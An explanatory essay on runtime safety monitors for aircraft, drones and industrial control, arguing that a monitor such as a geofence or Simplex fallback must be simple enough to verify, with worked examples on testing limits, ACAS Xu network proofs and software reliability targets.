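# Verifiable safety monitors: why a monitor must be simpler than the component it checks

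## The parts of a monitored system and what approval demands

A runtime safety monitor is a device or program that checks another part of a machine while the machine runs, and takes control from that part when danger approaches. Engineers add one when the part being checked, the *complex component*, is too complicated to verify to the level its dangers demand. This component may be a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer, but it need not involve machine learning. Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of recommendations from NASA, give the example of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on military aircraft, where the complex component is the pilot. The system's monitor detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, alerts the pilot, and takes the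 controls if the pilot does not respond. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) classes both human controllers and trained networks as functions that are difficult to verify.

Some authors call the *monitor* a supervisor, a checker or a safety bag, and many call the whole arrangement runtime assurance. The Simplex architecture is a common version. Engineers generally want the monitor to be simpler than the component it checks, largely because of the evidence an authority requires before it lets the machine operate.

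### One intervention, step by step

Suppose a neural network steers a drone that delivers parcels in a town, and the operator has permission to fly only inside a certain area. The danger is a fly-away, like the one Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues describe in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*. During a test in August 2010, an MQ-8 Fire Scout, a US Navy unmanned helicopter, stopped responding to commands and entered protected airspace around Washington. The same NASA team built Safeguard, a box that bolts onto almost any drone and keeps it inside its permitted area, so most of this example has a real counterpart.

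Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues, in *Defining a Good Geofence for UAS*, call the job conceptually simple: load the limits, navigate within them, identify an impending violation, and act to avoid it. Before take-off, the operator loads the permitted area into the monitor as a polygon with a floor and a ceiling. In flight, the monitor needs *trusted inputs*, in this case a position it can rely on. Safeguard carries its own high-grade satellite receiver, inertial sensors and altimeter. Because tall buildings block and reflect satellite signals, its designers also allowed for a second positioning system that works without GPS.

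If the network misreads a camera image and steers the drone towards the edge of the area, the monitor does not need to identify the error. It repeatedly compares the drone's position with the fence, and it must act before the drone reaches the fence because a drone takes some distance to stop. Safeguard computes ε, the greatest distance the drone could still travel after losing power to its motors, and draws a "terminate" boundary ε inside the real one. A warning boundary lies further in and scales with ε multiplied by a factor ρ, greater than 1, which the operator can tune. Crossing the warning boundary gives the autopilot or remote pilot a chance to turn round. If the drone reaches the terminate boundary, the monitor triggers the *switch*, which cuts off the network's steering commands and engages the *fallback*, the trusted action that takes over.

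The fallback for a multi-rotor drone above an empty field can be as crude as cutting power and letting it crash. Over a town, the operator would want at least a parachute. Other machines need a gentler fallback. In Auto GCAS, it is a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

A fallback that keeps flying needs a different margin. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, work one out for a fixed-wing craft whose fallback turns it round and flies it back to the centre of a circular safe region. Their monitor checks the position at least once every τ seconds. If the craft's speed never exceeds V<sub>x</sub> in one direction and V<sub>y</sub> in the other, then between two checks it can overshoot the safe region by at most

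d<sub>τ</sub> = τ √(V<sub>x</sub>² + V<sub>y</sub>²).

The turn itself takes up at most 2R, where R is the largest turning radius, so a band of width d<sub>τ</sub> + 2R around the safe region is enough to contain the craft. In a made-up example, both speed limits are 15 metres per second, the monitor checks every tenth of a second, and the turn rate is half a radian per second. The overshoot is then about 2 metres and the turn takes up to about 85, so the band is about 87 metres wide. The safe region must also be large enough for the craft to line up with its centre after the turn, which requires a radius above 120 metres in this example.

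The margin depends on the fallback, the delay between checks and a cap on the craft's speed. Calculating it requires no knowledge of the network's training or internal workings, so Slagel and colleagues can prove the craft stays inside while treating the network as a black box.

### What has to be trusted

The *trusted part* is everything that must work correctly for the safety claim to hold. Besides the monitor, it includes the switch, the fallback, and the sensors and tools they rely on. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on self-driving cars, also includes the arbiter, the mechanism that ensures the safety controller can veto the main controller.

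A monitor's inputs are easy to overlook. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines each signal in a monitored aircraft for ways it could cause harm, and lists a mistake in the geofence values as one cause. A monitor that correctly enforces the wrong geofence will let the aircraft leave the permitted area, or push it out. The analysis therefore requires the monitoring system to check its inputs against the aircraft's history and limits, and the units of any value an operator types in to be reasonably obvious.

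The boundary between the trusted part and the rest of the system also matters. A neural network usually comes with conventional software that cleans up its sensor data. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, warn against feeding the cleaned data to the monitor too, because this would put the monitor inside the network's boundary. The designer would then have to hold both to the same standard, either by lowering the monitor's or by raising the network's.

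### Verification, certification and assurance levels

*Verification* means showing by proof, analysis or test that a part meets its specification. The central question in Safeguard's specification is whether a point lies inside a polygon. One way to answer it is ray casting, which draws a line outward from the point and counts the polygon edges it crosses. Dill and colleagues used an interactive theorem prover, software that checks each step of a mathematical proof, to show that the function testing a single crossing is correct, as are many of the other core sub-functions. A complete proof of the method would be much harder. They suspect it amounts to proving the Jordan curve theorem, a result in topology known for being awkward to prove.

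Their proofs also assume infinitely precise numbers, while the real program rounds. To address this gap, the team ran the specification and the code on the same 500 polygons, with 200 test points each. Where the two disagreed about a point, the team checked that it lay very close to an edge. They do not claim a complete guarantee, even though they designed the system to be very simple.

*Certification* is a responsible authority's formal acceptance of the evidence that a system is safe enough for its use. For an airliner, this means design approval and a type certificate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) offers a lighter route for drones whose risk would not justify the full process. The operator submits a risk assessment, and the authority grants an operational authorisation. The targets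 are still strict, at fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours and, where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart, fewer than one mid-air collision per billion. The containment requirement, for keeping the drone within its flight area, is low, medium or high, depending partly on how many people live next to that area and whether crowds gather within a kilometre of it.

A document from the UK CAA, the British aviation regulator, sets a containment rule for drones. Where the neighbouring area is much riskier than the flight area, no single failure may take the drone beyond a buffer around its permitted volume. Many commercial drones already have a geofence, but it typically runs inside the autopilot, using the same processor and sensors. As Dill and colleagues point out, such a geofence fails when the autopilot does. The rule also requires an accepted development standard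 for any software whose errors could *directly* lead the drone outside the buffer. On a natural reading, adding an independent monitor shifts this requirement from the network to the monitor, because the monitor's errors, rather than the network's, could then directly lead the drone outside the buffer.

In aviation, an *assurance level* sets how rigorous development and verification must be, based on how bad a failure would be. EASA defines development assurance as the planned and systematic work of showing, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. In civil aviation, the levels run from A, the most stringent, to E. Fenn and colleagues describe a typical split in which a simple monitor is developed to level A and the complex function beside it to around level C.

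### Two ways for a monitor to fail

A monitor commits a *missed detection* when it should intervene but doesn't, and a *false alarm* when it intervenes although there is no danger. An intervention that comes too late to help also counts as a missed detection. For the delivery drone, a missed detection lets the aircraft fly over the nearby motorway, while a false alarm brings a healthy aircraft down by parachute.

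*Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats the choice of when to switch to the fallback as a trade-off between safety and efficiency. A cautious monitor switches too readily, while a relaxed one may let the aircraft leave its safe envelope. Brat and Pai accept that a more safety-critical monitor may raise more false alarms. How many are tolerable depends on the fallback. A gentle turn back towards the depot delays the drone by a few minutes, but a fallback that drops it into a street is itself a hazard, so the safety analysis should include false alarms too.

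### NASA's conditions for a monitor worth trusting

Brat and Pai wrote their recommendations, which they call preliminary, to inform the US Federal Aviation Administration and the industry's standards bodies. They start from the point that a monitoring scheme must be fit for its purpose and must not introduce hazards itself, and derive four principles from this. First, the scheme must be highly trusted. Second, its assurance must match the severity of the worst outcome it is meant to prevent. Third, its assurance must never be lower than that of the system it observes. Fourth, adding the scheme does not remove the need for that system's own assurance work, though the industry standard ASTM F3269-21 is more permissive on this point.

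Simplicity is listed separately, as the first characteristic of a trusted scheme. A *simple* scheme is less complex than what it observes, and simpler to specify and validate. (Validation checks that a specification describes the right behavior, whereas verification checks that the part meets the specification.) The scheme is also *benign*, meaning that it does what its designers intend and nothing else, and does not harmfully interfere. Finally, the scheme has a valid specification that engineers can correctly implement, they can verify the implementation with high assurance, and the scheme is dependable in service.

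Some of the detailed requirements would affect the design of the delivery drone. Whatever disables the network must not disable the monitor, so a shared power supply would need close scrutiny. The monitor must detect an impending violation and call the fallback in time to prevent it. The fallback must be safe from any viable state in which the monitor might call it, so a parachute that needs 30 metres to open would be unsuitable for a drone that cruises at a height of 20 metres.

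### The argument in four premises

The case for a simple monitor comes down to four claims.

1. Engineers cannot verify the complex component to the level its hazard demands.
2. The safety claim therefore rests on the monitor, which must reach that level.
3. Available methods reach that level only for sufficiently simple parts.
4. A part that simple can still recognise the danger in time and hand over to a safe fallback.

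For neural networks in aviation, Fenn and colleagues find no broadly accepted technique for determining the failure rates of machine-learned components, and no agreed way to demonstrate that one has reached a given assurance level. If the safety claim cannot rest on the component, it has to rest on another part of the system, and their level A monitor is the natural candidate. The switch, the fallback and the trusted inputs have to reach level A as well.

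The claim about available methods is partly about cost. Dill and colleagues describe using a very simple system, which is cost-effective to certify, to constrain a complex one that is harder and more expensive to certify. They add that certification may stay affordable if designers can keep the safety-critical systems small.

Authors often leave the last premise unstated. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, for example, goes in one sentence from the difficulty of proving properties of neural networks to runtime assurance as the most likely near-term path to certification. Slagel and colleagues state the premise as an assumption that the monitor detects the problem early enough for the fallback to correct it, and that the fallback can be trusted. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* postulates something close to it, that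 steering an aircraft along a planned route is far more complex than predicting whether it will be safe in the near future.

The argument needs this premise because the other three cover only what kind of monitor an authority could approve. A monitor that checks only whether the drone's battery is connected would be very easy to verify to level A, but it wouldn't stop the drone from flying out over the motorway.

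## What counts as simple

Under the third premise, available methods reach the required assurance level only for sufficiently simple parts, but the premise doesn't define how simple is sufficient. In their recommendation for NASA, Brat and Pai say that a monitor should be simpler than what it observes. This is *relative* simplicity, a comparison between two parts. A part has *absolute* simplicity if engineers can use available methods to verify it to the assurance level its hazard requires.

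Suppose the maker of the delivery drone replaces its geofence check with a 100,000-line program that also predicts wind, traffic and battery life. This program is probably simpler than a large neural network with many millions of learned numbers, because people wrote it in named parts and a reviewer can look up what each part does. But even if its developers left just one fault in every 10,000 lines, it contains about ten, and nobody could credibly claim that none of them would let the drone fly over the motorway. If the maker then replaces the network with one ten times larger, the monitor becomes simpler by comparison, but the evidence that the monitor works does not change.

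Relative simplicity explains why a monitor is worth adding. If the monitor were as hard to verify as the component, engineers might as well verify the component itself. But an authority approving the drone needs to know whether the evidence for the monitor is good enough, and only absolute simplicity helps with that.

### Definitions in use

An early definition of "simple" comes from computer security. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even though some of them might be hostile. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The complex component here is whatever program a user chooses to run. The mechanism that does the checking must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke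 it every time, and it must be small enough to be "subject to analysis and tests, the completeness of which ...".

The demand for completeness came partly from experience with "tiger teams", groups that tried to break into computers to test their security. Every attempt that Anderson's panel knew of had succeeded. Even a failed attempt would have shown little, because the team might have missed a flaw. Anderson argued that because the whole system's security rests on the checking mechanism, no one has a basis for certifying the system without establishing that the mechanism works in all cases.

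GCOS III, an operating system of the time, did not meet this standard. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended this check for most of the operating system, even when it was acting on a user's behalf. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, which Anderson judged too many to analyze and test completely.

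DO-254, an industry guidance document from April 2000, defines simple electronic hardware for aviation. DASA, the Australian military aviation regulator, quotes the definition in its rules. An item is simple only if a "comprehensive combination of deterministic tests and analyses", suited to the item's assurance level, can establish "correct functional performance under all foreseeable operating conditions with no anomalous behaviour"; otherwise it is complex. Because the tests must suit the assurance level, the same chip could presumably count as simple at level C and complex at level A.

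Regulators still use the 2000 edition. The FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022) adds criteria for applying it to custom chips, and EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* contains the same criteria. An assessor looks at how many functions and interfaces the chip has and how simple they are, how many independent clocks it runs on, how many states it can be in, and whether its blocks work independently. A maker whose chip qualifies as simple can submit much less documentation, but must still verify all of the chip's functions.

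Nuclear regulators approach the matter through testing. A plant usually has several copies of a digital safety system, and if they share a design mistake, they may all fail together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Under NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides reviewers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an applicant may drop such a failure from further analysis if the tests are complete enough. They must cover:

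- every possible combination and every possible sequence of inputs, including the full range of any analogue signal
- every path that the logic can follow
- every transition between modes of operation
- the correctness of every output in every case, against test cases fixed in advance.

The tests must also account for the system acting when it should not, which corresponds to a false alarm. These conditions apply to one exemption and do not define "simple", but NRC says that thorough testing works only if the design is simple enough to allow it. NRC expects few designs to qualify, and applicants can use other methods, such as building copies to different designs.

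IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, classes a system as *low complexity* if each component has well-defined failure modes and engineers can completely determine how the system behaves under fault conditions. This definition comes from *What Is A Low Complexity E/E/PE Safety-Related System?*, where Omron, a maker of industrial controls, reproduces the standard's text. The example is a set of limit switches, which a moving part presses at the end of its travel, wired to relays that cut the power to a motor. Users with dependable field experience of such a system may skip some of the standard's requirements if they can justify it, though Omron's *How Does IEC 61508 Apply To Low Complexity E/E/PE Safety-Related Systems?* warns that the conditions are very restrictive.

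That wording comes from a 2005 copy, and the current edition dates from 2010. IEC's vote on Part 1 of the third edition is due to close on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The draft that BSI, the British standards body, put out for comment still refers to low-complexity systems.

These definitions are all absolute, and none mentions the component that a monitor watches. A part counts as simple if somebody can finish checking it. Only Anderson's verdict on GCOS III includes a number of lines or states above which a part stops being simple.

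These criteria differ in what the checker looks for. Anderson, DO-254 and the NRC's tests mainly concern design mistakes, whereas the IEC category concerns hardware failures. A part can meet one kind of criterion and fail the other. For example, a ten-line program may give the right output for every input but run on a processor with too many failure modes for anyone to list. A monitor needs both kinds of evidence, since a broken processor can cause a missed detection as easily as a programming mistake can.

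As a working definition for approval, a part is simple enough if engineers can show, with methods available now and at the required assurance level, that it meets its whole specification under all foreseeable conditions, including its own hardware faults.

### How far exhaustive testing goes

The most direct way to meet that definition, at least for mistakes in the design, is to try everything. If a part has *n* bits of input and *s* bits of stored state, and a test rig runs *r* tests a second, then trying every input in every state takes

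T = 2<sup>n+s</sup> / r seconds.

A part with two 16-bit inputs and no memory has 2<sup>32</sup> cases, about 4.3 billion, and a rig that runs a million tests a second can test them all in about 72 minutes. A third 16-bit input raises the count to 2<sup>48</sup> and the time to about 8.9 years. A fourth raises the time to roughly 585,000 years. A thousand rigs working in parallel could test every case for three inputs in a little over three days, but would still need about 585 years for four.

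Even a modest check like the drone's geofence is close to the limit of what can be tested exhaustively. Sixteen bits for each horizontal coordinate divide a square 10 kilometres across into steps of about 15 centimetres, which is ample. Testing every position against one fixed polygon takes 72 minutes. Adding height as a third 16-bit input increases that to 8.9 years.

The designers can avoid this by keeping the height check separate from the polygon check. If analysis shows that neither can affect the other, they can test each on its own, and the height check adds less than a tenth of a second to the testing. This is why the independence of a chip's blocks is one of the FAA's criteria. It also helps explain the agency's warning that an item built entirely from simple items may itself be complex. Each check is easy to test alone, but the combination is not easy to test if the checks can interfere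 with each other.

Each bit of stored state also doubles the number of cases to test. If the monitor should intervene only after three bad readings in a row, it needs a two-bit counter, and testing takes nearly five hours instead of 72 minutes. If it instead remembers 16 bits about the drone's recent motion, testing again takes 8.9 years. The formula also assumes that testers can put the monitor directly into any state. If they can reach a state only by feeding in a series of readings, they have to test sequences, and even two successive positions make 2<sup>64</sup> cases.

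The polygon's corners are also inputs to the program, because the operator loads a new polygon for each job. Ten corners with two 16-bit coordinates each add 320 bits, which makes too many cases for any computer to test. A proof is therefore necessary, because it can cover all polygons at once. Dill and colleagues tested their code against its specification on 100,000 cases, which would take a tenth of a second at this rate. That is a tiny fraction of all possible cases, so the test could only supplement their proofs.

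Exhaustive testing also requires a correct answer for every case. No person can write down 4.3 billion expected outputs, so a second program usually has to produce them, and the test would miss any mistake that both programs make.

### Properties that people call simplicity

Engineers may mean any of five properties when they call a part simple. These properties often occur together, but each supports a different piece of the evidence.

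*Size* is the amount of code or data. It matters because people have to read the code and data, tools have to process them, and more code usually means more mistakes. The *number of states* is how many different situations a part can be in, counting everything it stores. Even a small part can have a great many states. For example, a program with a single 64-bit counter has more than any test rig could go through.

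A part is *deterministic* if the same inputs in the same state always produce the same output. Without this, a passed test is weak evidence, since the part might behave differently the next time. Programs tend to lose determinism when several processes run at once and the result depends on which finishes first. Chips that run on several independent clocks have a similar problem. Determinism isn't enough on its own. A typical trained neural network is a fixed calculation that gives the same answer every time, but engineers may still be unable to verify it.

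*Predictable running time* means engineers can put an upper limit on how long the part takes to respond. Slagel and colleagues' safety margin depends on this limit through τ, the delay between checks. The NRC lists predictable real-time processing among the design features that can contribute to a plant's defences.

Lastly, a part is *comprehensible* if a reviewer can follow why it does what it does. Tools can't fully replace this understanding, because even when a proof shows that a part meets its specification, a person still has to judge whether the specification describes the danger, which is easier if they understand the part.

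One might object that all five describe the part as its designers left it, when an authority needs to know how much checking remains. Sha takes this view in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, measuring a program's logical complexity by the number of states that engineers need to check. If they have formally verified the program and can use it as it is, its *residual* complexity is zero, so it counts as simple however large or complex it was to begin with.

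Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one that uses control laws from the older 747. Sha calls the secondary controller simple because those control laws had been in use for over 25 years and engineers understood them well. This stretches the idea somewhat, because long service is good evidence about the conditions those aircraft have met but doesn't cover every state as a proof does. The condition that engineers use the program unchanged also matters, because changing verified code can invalidate the proof and bring back some of the complexity.

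### Three hard cases

The five properties are easiest to tell apart in parts that have some of them to an extreme degree and lack others. Two such parts come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft to turn left, turn right or carry on. An early version stored its advice in a lookup table, which took up so much memory that researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) then set out to prove properties of those networks. A third example is a short program from number theory. It takes a whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1.

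| | Lookup table | Short program | ACAS Xu networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Over 2 gigabytes of data, very little code | About five lines | Under 3 megabytes of data |
| State kept between runs | The previous advice | None | The previous advice |
| Deterministic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Running time | Fixed | No proven limit if the starting number can be any size | Fixed |
| Comprehensible | The code is, the data isn't | Each step is, the overall behaviour isn't | The arithmetic is, the learned numbers aren't |

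With a lookup table, the aircraft's program turns the sensor readings into a position in the table and fetches the numbers stored there. A reviewer can check that code in an afternoon, but whether the aircraft turns the right way depends on the data. If each number takes four bytes, a 2-gigabyte table holds about 500 million of them. A person reading one a second without a break would need almost 16 years to read them all, while a computer can do it in under ten minutes.

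This makes the table simple enough in one respect, provided somebody can state what a correct entry looks like. For example, a program can check every relevant entry against the rule "When another aircraft is close and straight ahead, never advise carrying on." If the only justification for the numbers is that an optimisation program produced them, the safety claim depends on that program as well. The program then becomes one of the tools in the trusted part, and the table's trivial logic no longer helps much.

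A five-line program is not necessarily simple enough for a monitor. One such program halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 28, it takes 18 steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111 and climbs as high as 9,232. The Collatz conjecture, open since the 1930s, is that the program reaches 1 from every positive whole number. Mathematicians have found neither a counterexample nor a proof, so a monitor containing a loop like this one might never give its answer.

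Limiting the input to 16 bits changes the verdict, because there are only 65,535 positive numbers to try and a computer can run through them almost instantly. Every one reaches 1, and the slowest, 52,527, takes 339 steps. The same test would expose a program that stored its intermediate results in 16 bits, a mistake that a reader of the code could easily miss. Such a program would go wrong because one of the starting numbers climbs to about 593 million. The designer could also cap the number of steps and call the fallback when the program reaches the cap, which guarantees an answer in time without any number theory.

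Each ACAS Xu network takes in five quantities, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible pieces of advice. It has 300 artificial neurons in six layers between the inputs and the scores. Each neuron adds up its inputs using learned weights and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Each neuron is therefore either on or off, and fixing which ones are on reduces the network to a set of linear equations that standard software can handle.

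Three hundred neurons can be on or off in 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, but Katz and colleagues' method avoids trying them all. To prove a property, their software searches for an input that would break it. It starts with the linear part of the problem, leaves most of the on-or-off choices open, and splits the problem into two cases only where it has to. If it rules out every case, no input in the specified region can break the property, including the infinitely many that testing would not reach.

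The software proved several properties in this way. For example, it showed that almost all of the networks will not advise carrying on when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. It found inputs that violated two other properties, and in some cases it ran out of time. Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that the running time of every known method grows extremely fast with network size in the worst case. Rounding leaves a gap in this work, as it does in Dill and colleagues' polygon check. Here the proving software rounds numbers for speed, so a very small error could in principle affect a result.

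These networks are a counterexample to the idea that only code a person can follow is open to verification. Nobody can say what a given weight is for, yet engineers have proofs about the networks' behaviour. The example may not extend to every network, however. The inputs here are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can define the dangerous region in a line or two. For a network that looks at camera images, nobody knows how to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) suggests that some vision algorithms may be intrinsically unverifiable against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety, but that engineers could in principle formulate suitable properties for other kinds of learned system, such as planners.

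The proofs also cover only the listed properties, which did not include avoiding collisions. Each property concerns a single piece of advice at a single moment, whereas a collision results from a whole series of them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, analysed complete encounters between two aircraft. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies in a straight line, they found encounters that end in a collision. In Sha's terms, the networks' residual complexity is zero for the properties that Katz and colleagues proved, but collision avoidance, the property an authority would care about most, still had to be checked.

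## Why a simple monitor supports a stronger safety claim

Proofs about the ACAS Xu networks cover only the properties that somebody has written down. For the gravest hazards in aviation, engineers would have to run a complex component without an accident for hundreds of thousands of years to show beyond reasonable doubt that it is safe in other respects. A simple monitor avoids this problem because engineers can argue that it contains no dangerous fault at all, and they can support that claim without waiting for failures.

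### How long a test would have to run

Civil aviation aims to make each kind of catastrophic failure so rare that it never happens to any aircraft of a given type. The usual target is at most 10<sup>−9</sup> per flight hour. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give one explanation of this figure. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million hours. If ten onboard systems can each cause a catastrophe in ten ways, then for the fleet to have a good chance of avoiding all 100 kinds of failure, each must occur less than about once in a billion hours.

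Suppose a component fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. Its chance of running for T hours without failing is e<sup>−λT</sup>. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 10<sup>−9</sup>, engineers need a test so long that a component with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of surviving it:

e<sup>−T/1,000,000,000</sup> = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05) × 10<sup>9</sup> ≈ 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> hours.

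The test would take a single copy about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running day and night would need 34 years, and if one failed, the engineers would have to run an even longer test.

Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, for a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10<sup>−9</sup> over a ten-hour flight. A single copy that just met this target would run for over a million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years to produce one failure. They add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion about direct testing in 1993.

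A program fails less often as developers find and fix its bugs, so a curve fitted to the early results might predict its final reliability. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of its inputs after its developers had removed one bug, and on fewer than one in a thousand after they had removed six. On the fitted curve, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. The calculation also assumes that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the range of the data.

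Testing works better for less demanding targets. A reactor protection system acts only when the reactor needs shutting down, so engineers state its target as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it doesn't act when needed. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives the target for the main protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, as 10<sup>−3</sup>. By the same calculation as before, 95% confidence in that figure takes about 3,000 failure-free demands, and 10<sup>−4</sup> takes about 30,000. Littlewood and Rushby put the practical limit of this method at about 10<sup>−4</sup>. Even then, the tests must include each kind of demand in the same proportion as in real operation, and the testers need a dependable way to tell a right response from a wrong one.

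### Simplex and the case for a simple core

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) originally designed the Simplex architecture to let factories upgrade their control software without stopping production. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, they describe a plant whose research department had found a way to improve both yield and quality. The improvement required only a small software change, but the line manager refused to install it because the technician who wrote the program had left and the last attempt to modify the program had brought the whole process down.

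Critical systems commonly ran identical software on several computers and used the majority's output. This protects against a broken computer but not against a design mistake that all the copies share. It also makes upgrades awkward. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old copies outvote the new ones and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade a majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

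Simplex instead pairs two controllers that may behave quite differently, provided both can keep the plant safe. The complex controller normally runs the plant, and a simple, well-understood one serves as the fallback. Sha and colleagues compare the fallback to an airliner's oxygen masks, which are much less comfortable than a pressurised cabin but will keep the passengers alive.

Like the delivery drone's monitor, this monitor has to switch early enough for the fallback to work. Foo explains how to determine when it should switch in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, slides about Sha's later article of that name. Engineers first write down the plant's limits, such as a maximum engine speed. These limits enclose a region in a space with one dimension for each quantity that describes the plant. The engineers then compute the largest ellipsoid within that region from which the simple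 controller is sure to bring the plant back to its target without leaving the ellipsoid. The monitor switches when the plant reaches the ellipsoid's surface. Finding the ellipsoid takes some advanced mathematics, but engineers do it beforehand. While the plant runs, the monitor only has to put the current measurements into one quadratic formula and compare the result with a fixed number.

Sha also offered a general argument for spending money on a simple core, which rests on three postulates. More complex software is harder to make reliable, other things being equal. The last few bugs are much harder to find than the first. And every budget is finite, so a team that writes three versions of a program has less effort to spend on each. University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, teaching slides that draw on Sha's own, gives a formula that fits them:

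R = e<sup>−kCt/E</sup>

Here R is the probability that the software works without failure for a time t, C is its logical complexity, E is the development effort, and k is a constant. Doubling the complexity lowers R as much as halving the effort.

The formula makes it possible to compare designs on the same budget. Suppose that one complex version, with the whole budget behind it, has kCt/E = 0.2. It then fails during the mission with probability 1 − e<sup>−0.2</sup>, or about 18%. If the team instead writes three versions and takes a vote, each gets a third of the effort, so the exponent rises to 0.6 and each version works with probability r = e<sup>−0.6</sup> ≈ 0.55. At least two of the three must work, which happens with probability

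r<sup>3</sup> + 3r<sup>2</sup>(1 − r) ≈ 0.57.

The vote therefore fails about 43% of the time. In a third design, half the budget goes to a core with a tenth of the complexity and the other half to the complex component. The core's exponent is 0.2 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.04, so the core fails about 4% of the time.

These numbers and those for larger budgets in the table are illustrative. The middle column assumes that the three versions fail independently. The last column assumes that the core takes over successfully whenever it works.

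| Budget | One complex version fails | Vote among three complex versions fails | Simple core fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 43% | 3.9% |
| Ten times as large | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.40% |
| A hundred times as large | 0.20% | 0.011% | 0.040% |

Both sets of slides conclude that the vote is a poor use of money, and Foo reports that the single version does better nearly all the time. But this is only true of fairly unreliable software. Once a single version's chance of failure falls below about 4.4%, the vote does better, and on the largest budget it even beats the simple core taken alone. Safety-critical software ought to be well inside that range. (The comparison is a little unfair to the core, since its failure matters only if the complex component has failed too. If those two also failed independently, then on the largest budget both would fail in only about one mission in 600,000.)

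Foo also describes a recovery block, which keeps the three versions but replaces the vote with a test of each answer. If the first version's answer fails the test, the system tries the next version. On the original budget, a test that never makes a mistake would reduce the chance of failure to about 9%, half that of the single version. The improvement over the vote comes entirely from the test, which acts as a monitor.

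So the budget argument can't settle the matter by itself. The formula is also an assumption that satisfies the postulates rather than a measured law. Whether separately written programs fail independently matters more.

### Why the failure probabilities of complex versions don't multiply

N-version programming means having several teams write the same program and comparing the results. If three versions each fail once in a million executions and their failures are independent, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system voting once a second would then have about a 10<sup>−8</sup> chance of failing in an hour. Without independence, the chance could be as high as about 10<sup>−2</sup>, so assuming independence could understate it by a factor of up to about a million.

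In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes how people at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification. The researchers then ran the versions on a million inputs, and on average a version failed on 0.07% of them. If two versions with that failure rate failed independently, both would fail on the same input about once in two million inputs. Knight and Leveson found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently, and they rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed the result.

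Extra versions can still be useful. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the same experiments showed considerable benefits on average, and that Airbus aircraft with diverse flight-control software have flown for a very long time with apparently no critical failure of that software. But an authority can't determine how reliable one particular system is from an average benefit.

The likely reason for the joint failures is that some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee turned this idea into a model in 1985, and Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to teams that use different methods. For each demand, let θ<sub>A</sub> be the probability that a program written by method A fails on it, and θ<sub>B</sub> the same for method B. The average of θ<sub>A</sub> over all demands is A's overall probability of failure,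 pfd<sub>A</sub>. Even if the two teams never speak to each other, both programs fail on a random demand with probability

pfd<sub>A</sub> × pfd<sub>B</sub> + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>).

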